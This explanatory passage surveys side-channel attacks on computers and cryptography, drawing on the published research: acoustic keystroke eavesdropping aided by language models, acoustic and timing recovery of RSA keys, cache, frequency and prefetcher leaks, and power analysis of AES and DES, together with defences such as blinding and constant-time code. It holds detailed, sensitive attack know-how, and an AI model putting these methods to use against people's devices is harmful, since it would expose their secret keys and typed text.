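Zhuang and colleagues needed at least five minutes of typing to get good results. In *Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text* (2026), Okada, Ito and colleagues needed about 150 keystrokes, or roughly 50 seconds at the typical speed in their recordings.

They also group keystrokes by sound, but they don't immediately decide which letter each group represents. Instead, they give each group a list of probabilities, such as 60% E and 30% R, and feed these into a language model trained to fill in missing characters from the text on both sides. A large language model then corrects the resulting passage. Where the original and corrected versions roughly agree, the program uses the letters as labels and applies them to keystrokes that sound similar. It runs this process 50 times in all.

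Each result's score is based on how many single-character edits separate it from the true text, with 1 for a perfect match. With 150 keystrokes, the new method averaged 0.941 across four laptops and three texts. An older type of decoder scored 0.397 on the same recordings, even when the same large language model corrected its output. Evidently, short recordings contained enough information, but the older decoders failed to use it. The new method still needs more than 100 keystrokes to work this well, since it scored only 0.442 with 100.

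The method also worked through a wall. Using a contact microphone, which picks up vibrations in solid objects, Okada and colleagues reached scores of about 0.9 after 150 to 250 keystrokes, but moderate background noise in the room made the attack unreliable. (The NSA's history may cover something similar in a section headed "Seismics", which follows "Acoustics", but the agency withheld its text.) Recordings of other people's typing over Google Meet, Microsoft Teams and Zoom usually needed 200 to 250 keystrokes, but the researchers had switched off the noise suppression that might have removed the clicks. They also did a little of the work by hand, checking where keystrokes began and identifying one space by ear. The method relies on language throughout, so it doesn't target random passwords or card numbers.

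### Keyboards the attacker has never heard

Attacks that learn from the victim's prose can't work until the victim has typed some. An attacker who wants the first password of the day must therefore train on other keyboards in advance, as Asonov and Agrawal tried to do.

Neural networks have recognized keystrokes accurately in tests on the same keyboard they learned from. *Improving Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards Using Transformers and Large Language Models* (Park, Ayati and Cai, 2025) cites an experiment by Harrison and colleagues that identified 95% of keystrokes recorded by a phone and 93% of those recorded over Zoom, and it reports higher accuracy for both. The recordings consisted of 25 presses of each of 36 keys on a single keyboard, so these results don't show that keystroke recognition is easy in general.

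Maurya, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *DECKER*, recorded 53 people on 37 laptop keyboards and tested networks on keyboards left out of the training. Four standard networks lost about forty percentage points:

| Network | Keyboards used in training | New keyboards | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 88.5% | 47.9% | 40.6 |
| CoAtNet-S | 90.7% | 49.6% | 41.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 92.4% | 51.8% | 40.6 |
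| ECAPA-TDNN | 95.3% | 58.1% | 37.2 |
| DECKER | 98.9% | 81.3% | 17.6 |

Maurya's (2026) thesis on the same work, *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards*, explains the collapse. The resonance of the laptop's body alters the sound of each keystroke before it reaches the microphone. A network trained only for accuracy will use that resonance wherever it helps, so it learns a lot about particular keyboards. What it learned no longer applies on a new laptop, because the resonance is different.

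DECKER, the method in the last row, is designed to remove differences between keyboards from the signal. A trainable filter removes the resonance, and random distortions of the training sounds imitate unrecorded laptops. Training also penalises the network when a second network can identify the keyboard from its internal values, and rewards it for producing similar internal values for the same key on different keyboards. The filter contributed most, since without it accuracy on new keyboards fell from 81.3% to 63.7%. A test classifier could still identify the keyboard 21.7% of the time, down from 94.2% without the filter.

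Language models then corrected many of the remaining errors. Maurya and colleagues let the model choose only among keys that were plausible given the sound, so it couldn't invent a fluent sentence. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, raised the share of sentences recovered without any error from 42.6% to 58.7%, and GPT-4 raised it to 72.8%. GPT-4 also raised the share of correct characters from 81.3% to 93.2%. According to the thesis, most of the errors confuse neighbouring keys, whose vibrations share part of their path through the laptop. A neighbouring letter usually turns a word into a non-word, which language models are good at spotting.

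The 42.6% is surprisingly high. If 81.3% of characters were right and the errors fell at random, fewer than one 40-character sentence in a thousand would be entirely correct. The errors must be clustered, with few in some sentences and many in others, so the average is probably a poor predictor of how well the attack would work on any one laptop.

Language models helped much less with passwords. They raised the share recovered exactly by 8 to 12 percentage points for passwords like those people choose, and by at most two or three points for random strings. Zhuang and colleagues had done well on random passwords because their classifier had already learned the victim's own keyboard. A language model can't make up for the lack of that training when the characters follow no pattern.

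Real eavesdropping would also be harder than these tests because an eavesdropper would have to find the keystrokes in the sound by ear or by software. The researchers split the sound using the times at which a web page had registered each keypress. When they shifted those times at random by up to 30 milliseconds, accuracy on new keyboards fell to 69.6%.

### Hearing an RSA key

A computer makes a noise while it uses an RSA key. Listening to the keyboard can't reveal the key, because nobody types it. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013) trace the computer's noise to the circuit that keeps the processor's voltage steady, whose coils and capacitors vibrate as the processor's power use changes. Some people can hear this as a faint whine.

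Few experts thought the whine could be very useful. In their 2011 introduction to power analysis, Kocher and colleagues mentioned sound as a possible side channel but expected that "the quality of the resulting measurements is likely to be low". Their doubts were reasonable, because an ordinary microphone responds to at most about 20,000 vibrations a second, and a 2 GHz processor goes through 100,000 clock cycles during one of them. Shamir and Tromer had shown in 2004 that different RSA keys sound different, but nobody knew how to recover a key's digits from the sound.

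Genkin and colleagues found a way to make a single bit of the key affect a long stretch of computation. They attacked GnuPG, a widely used encryption program, with a 4096-bit RSA key. The key's two secret primes, p and q, are 2048 bits each. The attack makes the computer decrypt specially chosen messages to find q one bit at a time, starting with the most significant bit.

For example, suppose q is five bits long and the attacker knows only that the first bit is 1. The attacker sends the known bit, then a 0, then all 1s, which makes 10111, or 23. GnuPG first divides this number by q and keeps the remainder. If the second bit of q is 1, q is at least 24, so the remainder is 23. If the second bit is 0, q is at most 23, so the remainder is smaller, such as 4 when q is 19.

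With the real numbers, a 1 in the key leaves a very long number made up mostly of 1s, and a 0 leaves a number that looks random. GnuPG then multiplies by this number 2,048 times during one decryption. Its multiplication method splits a large number into halves and subtracts one half from the other, and subtracting one long run of 1s from another gives a long run of zeros. Another shortcut skips any 32-bit block that is zero, so the processor skips a lot of work when the key bit is 1 and hardly any when it is 0.

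Each of the 2,048 multiplications reaches that shortcut 9 × 7 = 63 times, or 129,024 times in all. One skipped block is too brief for a microphone to register, but the whole pattern lasts hundreds of milliseconds and changes the pitch of the whine. In one example, the strongest tone was at 35.2 kHz for a 0 and 38.1 kHz for a 1. Both tones are above the range of human hearing, but the researchers' microphone could record them. The count of 129,024 is exact only for the first few bits. The difference between the sounds of a 0 and a 1 becomes less clear in later bits, and the researchers needed extra techniques for a stretch of about a hundred bits.

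The attackers only had to listen for the top 1,024 of the 2,048 bits of the prime q. They could then write q = a + x, where a is the part they knew and x is an unknown number below 2¹⁰²⁴. Because a + x must divide the public number n exactly, Coppersmith's method can find x quickly, without trying every value, provided x is smaller than roughly the fourth root of n. For a 4096-bit n, the fourth root is about 2¹⁰²⁴, so half the bits of q are just enough.

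Recovering a key from a laptop in an ordinary office took about an hour. The attack recovered 1,024 bits in that time, or about one every 3.5 seconds, including repeated measurements and corrections. Designers of military systems used to accept covert channels that leaked one bit per second, more than three times that rate.

The attacker also needs the laptop to decrypt the chosen messages. Genkin and colleagues pointed to a popular email plug-in that decrypted incoming messages automatically, so an attacker could send them by email. The attack's range depended on the laptop and the microphone, and older laptops tended to be louder. A phone's microphone was enough from 30 centimetres away on some laptops. In the early version of the work, the attack recovered the key bits automatically from 4 metres using a microphone in a parabolic dish. The conference paper extends this to 10 metres, with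 a person helping to process the signal.

Shielding against radio emissions did little to stop the sound. A shielded enclosure needs vents to cool the computer inside, and the metal mesh over them blocks radio waves but lets sound through. Covering the mesh with cardboard severely weakened the signal, much as a piece of paper had for the NSA's engineers.

One of GnuPG's own protections helped the attackers. To stop the pattern of squarings and multiplications from revealing the exponent, its developers had recently made the program multiply for every bit and discard the results it didn't need. This doubled the number of multiplications that carried the acoustic signal and made their timing regular, which made the signal easier to record.

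Genkin and colleagues told the developers about the attack before publishing and helped them design a fix. The new version randomises each message before decrypting it, so the attacker's chosen number never reaches the multiplication. It resisted the attack when they tested it, but a listener could still tell which of several keys a computer was using. The researchers gave the example of an embassy that uses one key only in particular diplomatic circumstances. Someone who has heard that key before will know when those circumstances arise again.

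## How can running time give away a secret?

An attacker needs only a clock to measure how long a computation takes, and can sometimes do it from another building, whereas recovering GnuPG's key by sound required a microphone near the laptop.

### Kocher's attack on exponentiation

RSA software does an extra multiplication for every 1 in the binary form of the secret exponent, so the total running time depends partly on the number of 1s. In 1996, Kocher showed that an attacker can recover the whole exponent, not just the number of 1s, from total times alone, if the software uses the same exponent on enough different messages.

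The attack works because multiplying some large numbers takes slightly longer than multiplying others. The attacker knows the messages and how the software works. Once they also know the first few binary digits of the exponent, they can repeat the steps for those digits on their own computer and see which numbers go into the next step. They then try both values of the next digit, calculate how long the step should take for each message, and subtract that from the total time measured for that message.

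A right guess removes a real part of the total, so what remains varies less from message to message. A wrong guess gives the times of a calculation that the victim's machine never did, and subtracting those adds variation. Suppose an exponentiation has only two steps, each of which takes 1 or 3 microseconds depending on the message:

| Message | Real first step | Real second step | Measured total | First step predicted from a wrong guess | Total minus right prediction | Total minus wrong prediction |
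|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The measured totals have a variance (the average squared distance from their mean) of 2. Subtracting the right prediction lowers it to 1, and subtracting the wrong one raises it to 3.

In general, let the exponent have w digits, let Var(t) be the variance of one step's time, and let Var(e) be the variance from measurement error and other overhead. If the attacker has guessed the first b digits correctly, the variance of what remains is

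Var(e) + (w − b) Var(t).

If only the first c of those b digits are right, it is

Var(e) + (w + b − 2c) Var(t),

because c steps have each removed one Var(t) and the other b − c have each added one. Kocher's paper prints the second expression with w − b + 2c, which must be a misprint. With no correct digits at all, it would give the same variance as a completely correct guess, and the paper's next formula agrees with w + b − 2c.

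If the attacker guesses one digit wrong, every number they calculate after it is wrong too, so later guesses stop lowering the variance. The attacker can notice this and go back to correct the digit.

Kocher tested the idea on a 120 MHz Pentium with a 256-bit exponent. The whole calculation took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of only 235 microseconds. For j timings and negligible measurement error, he estimated the chance that the right guess leaves the smaller variance as

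Φ(√(j(b − c) / (2(w − b)))),

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. The software handled two binary digits per step, which left 127 steps to guess. With 250 timings, the formula gives 84% for the first of them, which is the hardest, and in his trials the right guess won 88.5% of the time. An attacker would therefore still make mistakes over 127 steps and would have to correct them. The formula also implies that the number of timings needed grows only in proportion to the length of the exponent.

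Adding random delays is a weak defence because the attacker can average them out. The number of measurements needed grows with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, random delays with a standard deviation of one second, a hundred times the original variation, increase the number of measurements needed from 1,000 to 10 million. Users would also have to wait several seconds for each operation.

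He recommended blinding instead. Before decrypting C, the computer picks a random number r and multiplies C by rᵉ. Decryption then gives Cᵈ × r, and dividing by r leaves the right answer. The attacker no longer knows which number went into the exponentiation, so they can't predict how long any step will take. GnuPG's developers later used the same kind of randomisation against the acoustic attack.

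### A web server's key over a network

Kocher's attack fails against most web servers' RSA software, which computes one half of the result with the secret prime p and the other half with q, because an attacker who doesn't know the primes can't reproduce the intermediate steps. In 2003, Brumley and Boneh's *Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* showed that a server running OpenSSL, the most widely used open-source library for encrypted web traffic, was still vulnerable to a timing attack. Many people had believed that a server's other work would hide such small differences in time.

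Their attack finds q, the smaller prime, one binary digit at a time. The attacker takes the digits already known and fills the rest with zeros to get a number g, then makes a second number by changing the first of those zeros to 1. If q is 19 (10011 in binary) and the attacker knows only the first digit, the two numbers are 16 and 24. Since q lies between them, its second digit is 0. If that digit were 1, both numbers would be at or below q.

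The attacker can tell these cases apart because OpenSSL's decryption time changes abruptly as the input g passes q. OpenSSL took remainders by Montgomery reduction, which sometimes needs an extra subtraction. The chance of one is (g mod q)/2R, where R is a fixed power of two, so extra subtractions become more common as g approaches q from below and almost disappear just above it. Fewer subtractions make decryption faster just above q, but the remainder there is also a short number, and OpenSSL used a slower routine to multiply numbers of different lengths. The subtractions had the larger effect for about the first 32 digits and the slower routine usually did after that, so the attacker looks for a large time difference in either direction.

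To get a clear difference for each binary digit they recovered, Brumley and Boneh timed 400 numbers near g and 400 near the second number, seven times each. They needed only half of q's 512 digits, because Coppersmith's method supplies the rest, as it did in the acoustic attack. For a 1024-bit key, the attack took 2 × 400 × 7 × 256 = 1,433,600 queries and about two hours. The server rejected every query as badly formed, but the attacker needed only its response time.

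The attack also worked on a web server in a building half a mile away, across three routers. Crosby, Wallach and Riedi note in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* that it did not work across the Internet, where delays vary more.

Small changes to the software had large effects. Adding six instructions that do nothing reversed the sign of the time difference at one digit, and compiling OpenSSL without optimisation cut the number of queries needed to fewer than 359,000. So a developer who finds no leak in one version can't assume that the next is safe. OpenSSL already offered blinding as an option, which reduces speed by 2% to 10%, and its developers turned it on by default after this work. Brumley and Boneh confirmed that blinding stopped their attack.

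### Watching another program's memory

An attacker who can run a program on the victim's computer can learn much more than the total running time. *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) reports that fetching data takes about 0.3 billionths of a second from the fastest cache and 50 to 150 billionths from main memory. A program can easily measure that difference.

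The cache holds copies of fixed-size blocks of memory, often 64 bytes long. A block's address determines which small group of slots, called a set, can hold it. Researchers attacked the Athlon 64, whose fastest cache had 512 sets of two slots each. The operating system stops programs from reading each other's data, but the programs' blocks still compete for the same slots.

In Prime+Probe, the attacker fills the cache with their own data, lets the victim run, and then times how long it takes to read that data again. A slow read means that something, probably the victim, has used memory that maps to the same part of the cache. Random delays in the victim's program don't prevent this, because the attacker times only their own reads. *GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also describes Flush+Reload, which works when two programs share memory. The attacker removes a shared block from the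 cache and reads it later. A fast read shows that the victim has used the block since it was removed.

When NIST chose AES in 2000, it considered table lookups safe from timing attacks. Fast AES software relies heavily on these lookups, using four tables that combine the S-box with the mixing that follows it. Each table has 256 four-byte entries, so it fills 16 blocks of 64 bytes, with 16 entries in each block. In the first round, the program looks up entry X ⊕ K, where X is a data byte and K is a key byte. The first hexadecimal digit of X ⊕ K determines which block contains the entry.

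Suppose the data byte is 3A and the attacker sees that the program read block 6. The first digit of the key byte must then be 3 ⊕ 6 = 5. In practice, one observation isn't enough, because the program looks things up in each table 36 times during an encryption and so touches most of the blocks. The attacker instead rules out any guess at the key digit that would require reading a block the program never touched. Any particular block has a chance of (15/16)³⁵, or about 10%, of going untouched by the other 35 lookups, so a few dozen relevant encryptions leave only the right guess.

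This gives half of each key byte, or 64 of the 128 bits. Tromer and colleagues found the remaining bits from lookups in the second round, which depend on several key bytes at once. They worked on the bits in four groups, each with 65,536 combinations to test.

The researchers recovered a full key from OpenSSL after 300 encryptions, which took 13 milliseconds. Against Linux's disk encryption, they needed 800 writes to a file, 65 milliseconds of measurement and three seconds of analysis. Those figures apply only if the attacker knows how the computer has arranged its memory. Without that knowledge, the attack on OpenSSL took 8,000 encryptions. The researchers had also set the disk encryption to a simpler mode than the recommended one, and the recommended mode makes the attack less efficient. In another version of the attack, they obtained key bits without knowing either the data or its encrypted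 form, by watching the cache while another program encrypted.

Daniel Bernstein independently found a simpler attack that uses only the total time of each encryption. It compares the victim's timings with reference timings from an identical system whose key the attacker knows, so it is a profiled attack. In *AES cache timing attack*, Bernstein (2005) explains that the timings gave him 105 bits of the key and that he searched the remaining 2²³ possibilities using one message whose encrypted form he knew. The method is easy to move to another computer but works poorly when timings are noisy. When Tromer and colleagues ran his code against Linux's disk encryption, they found no signal after ten hours.

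### Constant-time code

Programmers can prevent most of these attacks by writing constant-time code, in which neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses depend on secret data. A constant-time program can't skip a multiplication because a key digit is 0, or use a key byte to choose a table entry. It might instead read the whole table every time and keep the entry it needs. Programmers can also implement AES without tables, but it then runs considerably slower. The running time of constant-time code may still vary, as long as the secret doesn't affect it.

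However, the programmer controls only the source code. The compiler that translates it into instructions, or the processor that runs them, can make the running time depend on the secret again. OpenSSL's developers had written its RSA code to run in constant time, but in *CacheBleed*, Yarom, Genkin and Heninger recovered 4096-bit keys from it after observing 16,000 operations. They exploited tiny delays that occur when two programs use the same section, or bank, of an Intel processor's cache at once.

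### A division in post-quantum software

Kyber, which NIST has standardised as ML-KEM, is a method for agreeing on a secret key that should resist attacks by quantum computers. Its official reference code avoided branches and memory addresses that depend on secrets, but it divided secret numbers by 3329, and processors take longer to divide some numbers than others. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) showed that compilers often kept this division when asked to make the program small, a common choice for small devices. Programmers could reasonably have missed this, because a quick test would usually show the compiler replacing division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication.

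One attack targeted a Raspberry Pi 2, on which the division takes 20 clock cycles longer once the number being divided reaches 3329. The secret key in the attacked version of Kyber consists of 512 whole numbers between −3 and 3. The attacker sends a message designed so that one step of decryption computes 208 − 72s, where s is one of these numbers. If s is between −3 and 2, the result lies between 64 and 424, and the division that follows is fast. If s is 3, the result is −8, which becomes 3321 because Kyber counts modulo 3329, and the division is slow. Other messages test for the other values.

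Real timings are noisy, so the attack had to repeat these tests many times. It recovered the full key in all ten trials, each taking two to three and a half hours. A second attack exploited another division in the same code and took about four minutes on a small Arm processor, using 6,144 messages. In that test the target counted its own clock cycles, but the attack also worked when a separate device did the timing.

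Maintainers of the affected libraries patched them quickly. Wiz's vulnerability database entry *GHSA-9763-4f94-gfch* describes how the CIRCL library removed the division. It adds that typical encrypted web connections were not at risk, because they use each Kyber key only briefly and the attack needs many decryptions with the same key. Bernstein and colleagues also built a tool that looks for variable-time instructions acting on secret data. They ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic implementations and found several other potential leaks.

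### Processor speed that depends on the data

Even if a program always takes the same number of clock cycles, the cycles can vary in length. Modern processors raise and lower their clock frequency to stay within limits on power and heat, and power use depends on the data. A processor can therefore run at a slightly different speed when it adds 2022 and 23823 than when it adds 2022 and 24436.

In the 2022 paper *Hertzbleed*, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues used this to steal keys remotely from constant-time versions of SIKE, another candidate for resisting quantum computers. Frequency responds to average power use, not single operations, so they chose messages that made many thousands of operations use more or less power depending on whether a guess about one key bit was right. The acoustic attack on GnuPG had amplified a single bit in much the same way. Hertzbleed also means that an attacker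 can sometimes exploit a power leak by measuring only time.

According to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, Intel acknowledged that the attack affected all its processors, and AMD acknowledged that it affected several of its own. Neither company planned to change the processors' built-in software, though Intel published advice for programmers. Switching off the feature that temporarily raises the frequency usually stops the leak, but it slows the computer significantly. Cloudflare and Microsoft made their SIKE software reject the dangerous messages, which slowed decryption by 5% for Cloudflare and 11% for Microsoft.

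Mathematicians have since broken SIKE by other means, so the attack on it no longer matters. The frequency leak still matters, because the researchers reported in 2023 that it also affected constant-time versions of ECDSA, a widely used signature method. They also used the leak in Google Chrome to read one website's pixels from another website.

### A prefetcher that treats data as addresses

A prefetcher is a circuit that predicts which data a program will need next and loads it into the cache early. Most prefetchers base their predictions only on the addresses a program has already used, and constant-time code keeps secrets out of those addresses. Apple's M-series processors also have a prefetcher that examines the data itself. If a value looks like a memory address, the prefetcher loads whatever is stored there. A secret value can then leave a trace in the cache even though the program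 never used it as an address.

Earlier researchers had discovered this prefetcher but thought it was activated only when a program worked through a list of addresses in an unusual way. Chen and colleagues found that loading a single value was enough to activate it. Suppose a program stores s ⊕ x, where s is a secret and x is the attacker's input. The attacker chooses x so that the result looks like an address only if a guess about part of s is right, then checks the cache to see whether the prefetcher was activated. Once a guess succeeds, the attacker moves on to the next part of s.

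On Apple's M1, this attack extracted keys from constant-time versions of four methods, including RSA and Kyber. The attacker must be able to run an ordinary program on the same machine and make the victim's software process inputs of the attacker's choice.

The researchers told Apple in December 2023, and Apple was still investigating when they published the following year. OpenSSL's developers replied that they don't defend against attacks from another program on the same computer, and the Go language's cryptography team rated the problem as low severity. Kyber's designers agreed that software could run for now on the M1's slower cores, which lack the prefetcher, but that a lasting solution would need new hardware.

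According to the attack's website, *GoFetch*, programmers can switch the prefetcher off on the M3 with an existing setting, but this setting doesn't work on the M1 or M2. In April 2024 the programmer Hector Martin found another setting that works on those two, although macOS did not support it at the time. Intel's 13th-generation processors have a similar but more selective prefetcher, which resisted the original attack. By December 2024, the researchers had worked out its rules too and found ways to leak information even when the value the prefetcher picks up is not a valid address.

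## How can power consumption give away a key?

Hertzbleed turns differences in a processor's power use into differences in speed, which an attacker can time from a distance. An attacker who can reach a device's power line can measure the power directly. This gives much more information than timing, because the recording shows what the device was doing at every moment. Kocher and colleagues measured a smartcard's power use 100 million times a second while it encrypted with AES. They took some 300,000 measurements in about three milliseconds, and all ten rounds of the cipher were visible in the recording.

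### Reading a key from a single trace

In simple power analysis, the attacker interprets a trace directly, often by eye. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), explain that this works when the sequence of operations depends on the secret, as it does when RSA software multiplies only for the 1s in its exponent. On one device, multiplying used more power than squaring, so each squaring made a low bump in the trace and each multiplication a taller one. A low bump followed by a tall one meant 1, and a low bump alone meant 0. For the exponent 13, or 1101 in binary, the trace would show

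low–tall, low–tall, low, low–tall.

One decryption is enough, and the attacker doesn't need to know the message.

If nothing stands out in one trace, subtracting it from another may help. Kocher and colleagues did this with two traces from a device running the command that authenticates a mobile phone subscriber. The difference was nearly flat until the two calculations took different branches, one lasting 20 clock cycles and the other 41. On a device that computed RSA in two halves, a bump appeared only when the decrypted message was larger than the prime q. They could then find q by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, much as Brumley and Boneh had done with a web server's response times.

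Simple power analysis can also break a real lock. *Power Side-Channel Attack Analysis* (Randolph and Diehl, 2020) describes an attack on a high-security electronic lock, demonstrated at a 2016 hacker conference. When someone entered any code, even a wrong one, the lock read the correct code from its memory chip to compare the two, and the correct code was visible in the power trace.

Programmers can remove most of these patterns by writing constant-time code, but on some chips a single instruction still uses visibly different amounts of power for different numbers. Dedicated cipher circuits are harder to read by eye. In 1999, Kocher and colleagues reported that power use in most of them varied too little for simple power analysis to reveal a key.

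### Sorting and averaging many traces

Constant-time code still processes secret data, and the power the chip draws varies slightly with the data's value. Differential power analysis uses statistics to find these variations even when they are much smaller than the noise.

With AES, the attacker looks for the moment in the first round when the device computes I = S[X ⊕ K] from a known data byte X and a secret key byte K. The attack has five steps:

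1. The attacker records a trace for each of many encryptions, all with the same key but with different data.
2. The attacker guesses K and calculates what I would be in each encryption.
3. Traces for which the last bit of I should be 1 go into one pile, and those for which it should be 0 go into another.
4. The attacker averages each pile at every moment in time and subtracts one average from the other.
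5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for all 256 values of K, the attacker picks the one that leaves the largest difference.

Kocher and colleagues demonstrated this with 4,000 smartcard traces. At the moment of the first S-box lookup, the measurements averaged 116.9 units when the last bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0. (Either value can use more power, depending on the design of the chip.) Individual measurements varied by about 10 units within each group, so a guess based on one measurement would be right only about 60% of the time. But with around 2,000 traces in each group, the random error in the difference between the averages is only about 0.3 units, which makes a difference of 5 units unmistakable.

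A wrong guess at K gives the wrong input to the S-box, which scrambles its input enough that the predicted bit is right only about half the time. Each pile then contains roughly equal numbers of real 0s and real 1s, so the difference between the two averages is close to zero. In this example, the correct key byte, 103, produced large spikes, while the neighbouring guesses of 101, 102, 104 and 105 gave much flatter lines.

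The attacker doesn't need to know when the lookup happens, because the spike appears at that moment and the rest of the line stays close to zero. The attacker also doesn't need to know the other 15 key bytes. Processing those bytes changes the chip's power use too, but the changes are unrelated to how the traces were sorted, so they average out like other noise. The attacker can therefore confirm one byte, then sort the same traces again to test the next.

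Testing the 16 bytes separately keeps the total at 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

The attack is also quick. Kocher and colleagues recorded 65,536 encryptions on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture, and found the complete AES key in 125 seconds, including recording time. They knew only the encrypted output, so they attacked the last round by working backwards from it.

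The original 1999 attack was on DES, the US standard cipher before AES. DES uses its key in six-bit pieces, so the attacker needed only 512 guesses, 64 for each of eight pieces. These gave 48 of the key's 56 bits, and the attacker could find the last eight by trying all 256 combinations. In one measurement, a single bit changed the current by about 40 millionths of an amp, several times smaller than the ordinary variation at that moment.

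### Predicting how much power a value will use

Sorting by one bit ignores the other seven bits of the byte, which also affect the power. An attacker can use all eight with a leakage model, an assumption about how the signal depends on the data. The usual assumption is that power rises with the Hamming weight, the number of 1s in the value. In correlation power analysis, the attacker predicts the Hamming weight for every trace and calculates how closely the predictions and measurements rise and fall together.

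Take five encryptions with data bytes 00 to 04 in hexadecimal, and suppose that the real key byte is 30. The attacker is comparing it with a wrong guess, 50. The S-box outputs below are the real ones from AES, but the power measurements are invented:

| Data byte | Output if key is 30 | Hamming weight | Output if key is 50 | Hamming weight | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 04 | 1 | 53 | 4 | 12 |
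| 01 | C7 | 5 | D1 | 4 | 20 |
| 02 | 23 | 3 | 00 | 0 | 17 |
| 03 | C3 | 4 | ED | 6 | 17 |
| 04 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 14 |

If h is a predicted weight and w the measured power, their correlation is

ρ = Σ(h − h̄)(w − w̄) / √(Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(w − w̄)²),

where a bar means an average. The result is 1 if the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and near 0 if they are unrelated. Both sets of weights average 3, and the measurements average 16. For key byte 30, the correlation is 19/√(10 × 38) = 0.97. For 50, it is 4/√(24 × 38) = 0.13, so 30 is much the better guess. With only five traces, one of the other 254 candidates could easily match just as well by chance, so a real attack needs more.

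Brier, Clavier and Olivier, in *Correlation Power Analysis with a Leakage Model* (2004), showed how much it helps to model all the bits that affect power consumption. If power depends equally on m independent bits and the attacker predicts only l of them, the correlation between predicted and measured power is √(l/m) of what it would be if the attacker predicted all m. Predicting one bit of a byte therefore gives only about 35% of the correlation that predicting all eight would.

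They also improved on Hamming weight. A chip uses power mainly when its wires change from 0 to 1 or back, so what matters is how many bits of the new value differ from whatever was on the wires before. If D is the new value, R the old one and H the Hamming weight, their model is

W = a × H(D ⊕ R) + b,

where W is the power, a sets the size of the effect and b covers everything else, including noise. On one chip, R turned out to be the code of an instruction that had just travelled along the same wires. When R is all zeros, the formula reduces to ordinary Hamming weight. Getting one of R's eight bits wrong lowers the correlation by a quarter.

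A crude model can lead an attacker to the wrong key however much data they collect. In one of the S-boxes of DES, for example, two different key guesses give the same first output bit for 56 of the 64 possible inputs. An attacker using the wrong guess therefore sorts most traces correctly and gets what Brier and colleagues call a "ghost peak". When they sorted traces by single bits on an 8-bit chip, using far more than 200 traces did not improve the ranking of the guesses. With their fuller model, 40 traces were enough to rank the right guess first for all eight pieces of the first-round DES key. The right guesses had correlations of 87% to 92%, compared with 67% to 77% for the closest wrong guesses. But they had calibrated the model to this chip in advance, and the chip had no protection against power analysis.

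### Templates and neural networks

An attacker who can study a copy of the device can measure how it leaks instead of assuming a leakage model. In *Template Attacks* (2002), Chari, Rao and Rohatgi used such a profiled attack on RC4, a cipher that mixes its key into a 256-byte table before it starts encrypting. A well-designed system does this only once with each key, so the attacker gets a single trace and can't average away the noise. The noise was large enough that two traces made with the same key could differ more than two made with different keys.

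Chari and colleagues therefore measured the noise as well as the signal. On a device they could program, they recorded 2,000 traces for each of several candidate key bytes. For each candidate, they calculated the average power at 42 chosen moments and how the noise at those moments varied together. These figures make up a template. To test a candidate, the attacker subtracts its average from the target's trace, which leaves a list of 42 differences, n. If the candidate is right, n is pure noise, and its probability is proportional to

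exp(−½ nᵀΣ⁻¹n) / √|Σ|,

where Σ is the table of noise covariances and |Σ| its determinant. The attacker picks the candidate that makes n most probable.

When Chari and colleagues treated the 42 moments as independent, they misclassified up to 35% of the traces for similar key bytes. With full templates, which included all the covariances, they identified the right byte from a single trace 99.3% of the time, out of ten candidates chosen because they were hard to tell apart. They estimated that this would fall to about 95% with all 256 candidates. Such errors would add up over a long key, so they proposed keeping more than one candidate at each step and discarding the wrong ones as they analyzed later bytes.

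A neural network can learn how traces relate to data without anyone choosing which moments to analyse or describing the noise. *Study of Deep Learning Techniques for Side-Channel Analysis* (Prouff, Strullu and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a classification problem, like recognising objects in photographs. The paper also introduced ASCAD, a collection of recordings from an AES program on a small chip, so that researchers could compare their methods on the same data. The recordings capture the chip's electromagnetic emissions, which are analysed in the same way as power consumption.

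Poudel and Rahimi (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset*, recovered one of the 16 key bytes with about 65 attack traces. They had first trained their network on 50,000 traces for which they knew the key. For each new trace, the network gave a probability for every possible S-box output, and its first choice was right only 0.81% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.39% of the time. This small advantage was enough because they could combine the traces. For each key guess K, they added up

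log P(S[Xᵢ ⊕ K] | trace i)

over all the traces, where P is the probability the network gave to the output that K implies. The right key byte gets slightly more than its share of probability on average, and after about 65 traces it had the highest total.

Egger, Schamberger and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Second Look at the ASCAD Databases* that the target was also protected by masking, which splits a secret into random shares so that no single measured value depends on it. An attacker then has to combine information from different moments. On the same stretches of recording, an ordinary correlation attack failed to find the byte that Poudel and Rahimi recovered, and a version that combined pairs of moments needed 620 traces. However, the ordinary attack found the first two key bytes with only 19 and 12 traces, so the masking evidently did little to protect them.

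The figure of 65 traces is probably too low, because these recordings use the same key for training and for the attack. Egger and colleagues call this unrealistic and found that it exaggerates how well the networks perform. On a second set of recordings with varying training keys, Poudel and Rahimi's original network failed. A different design succeeded with about 30 attack traces, but only after training on 200,000. In both sets, the attacker knew the data being encrypted and had traces already lined up in time.

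### The smartcard scare

Smartcards were an obvious target for power analysis. A card draws its power from the terminal, so anyone who controls the terminal can measure how much it uses. Sometimes the attacker is the cardholder, who might want to forge credit on a prepaid card.

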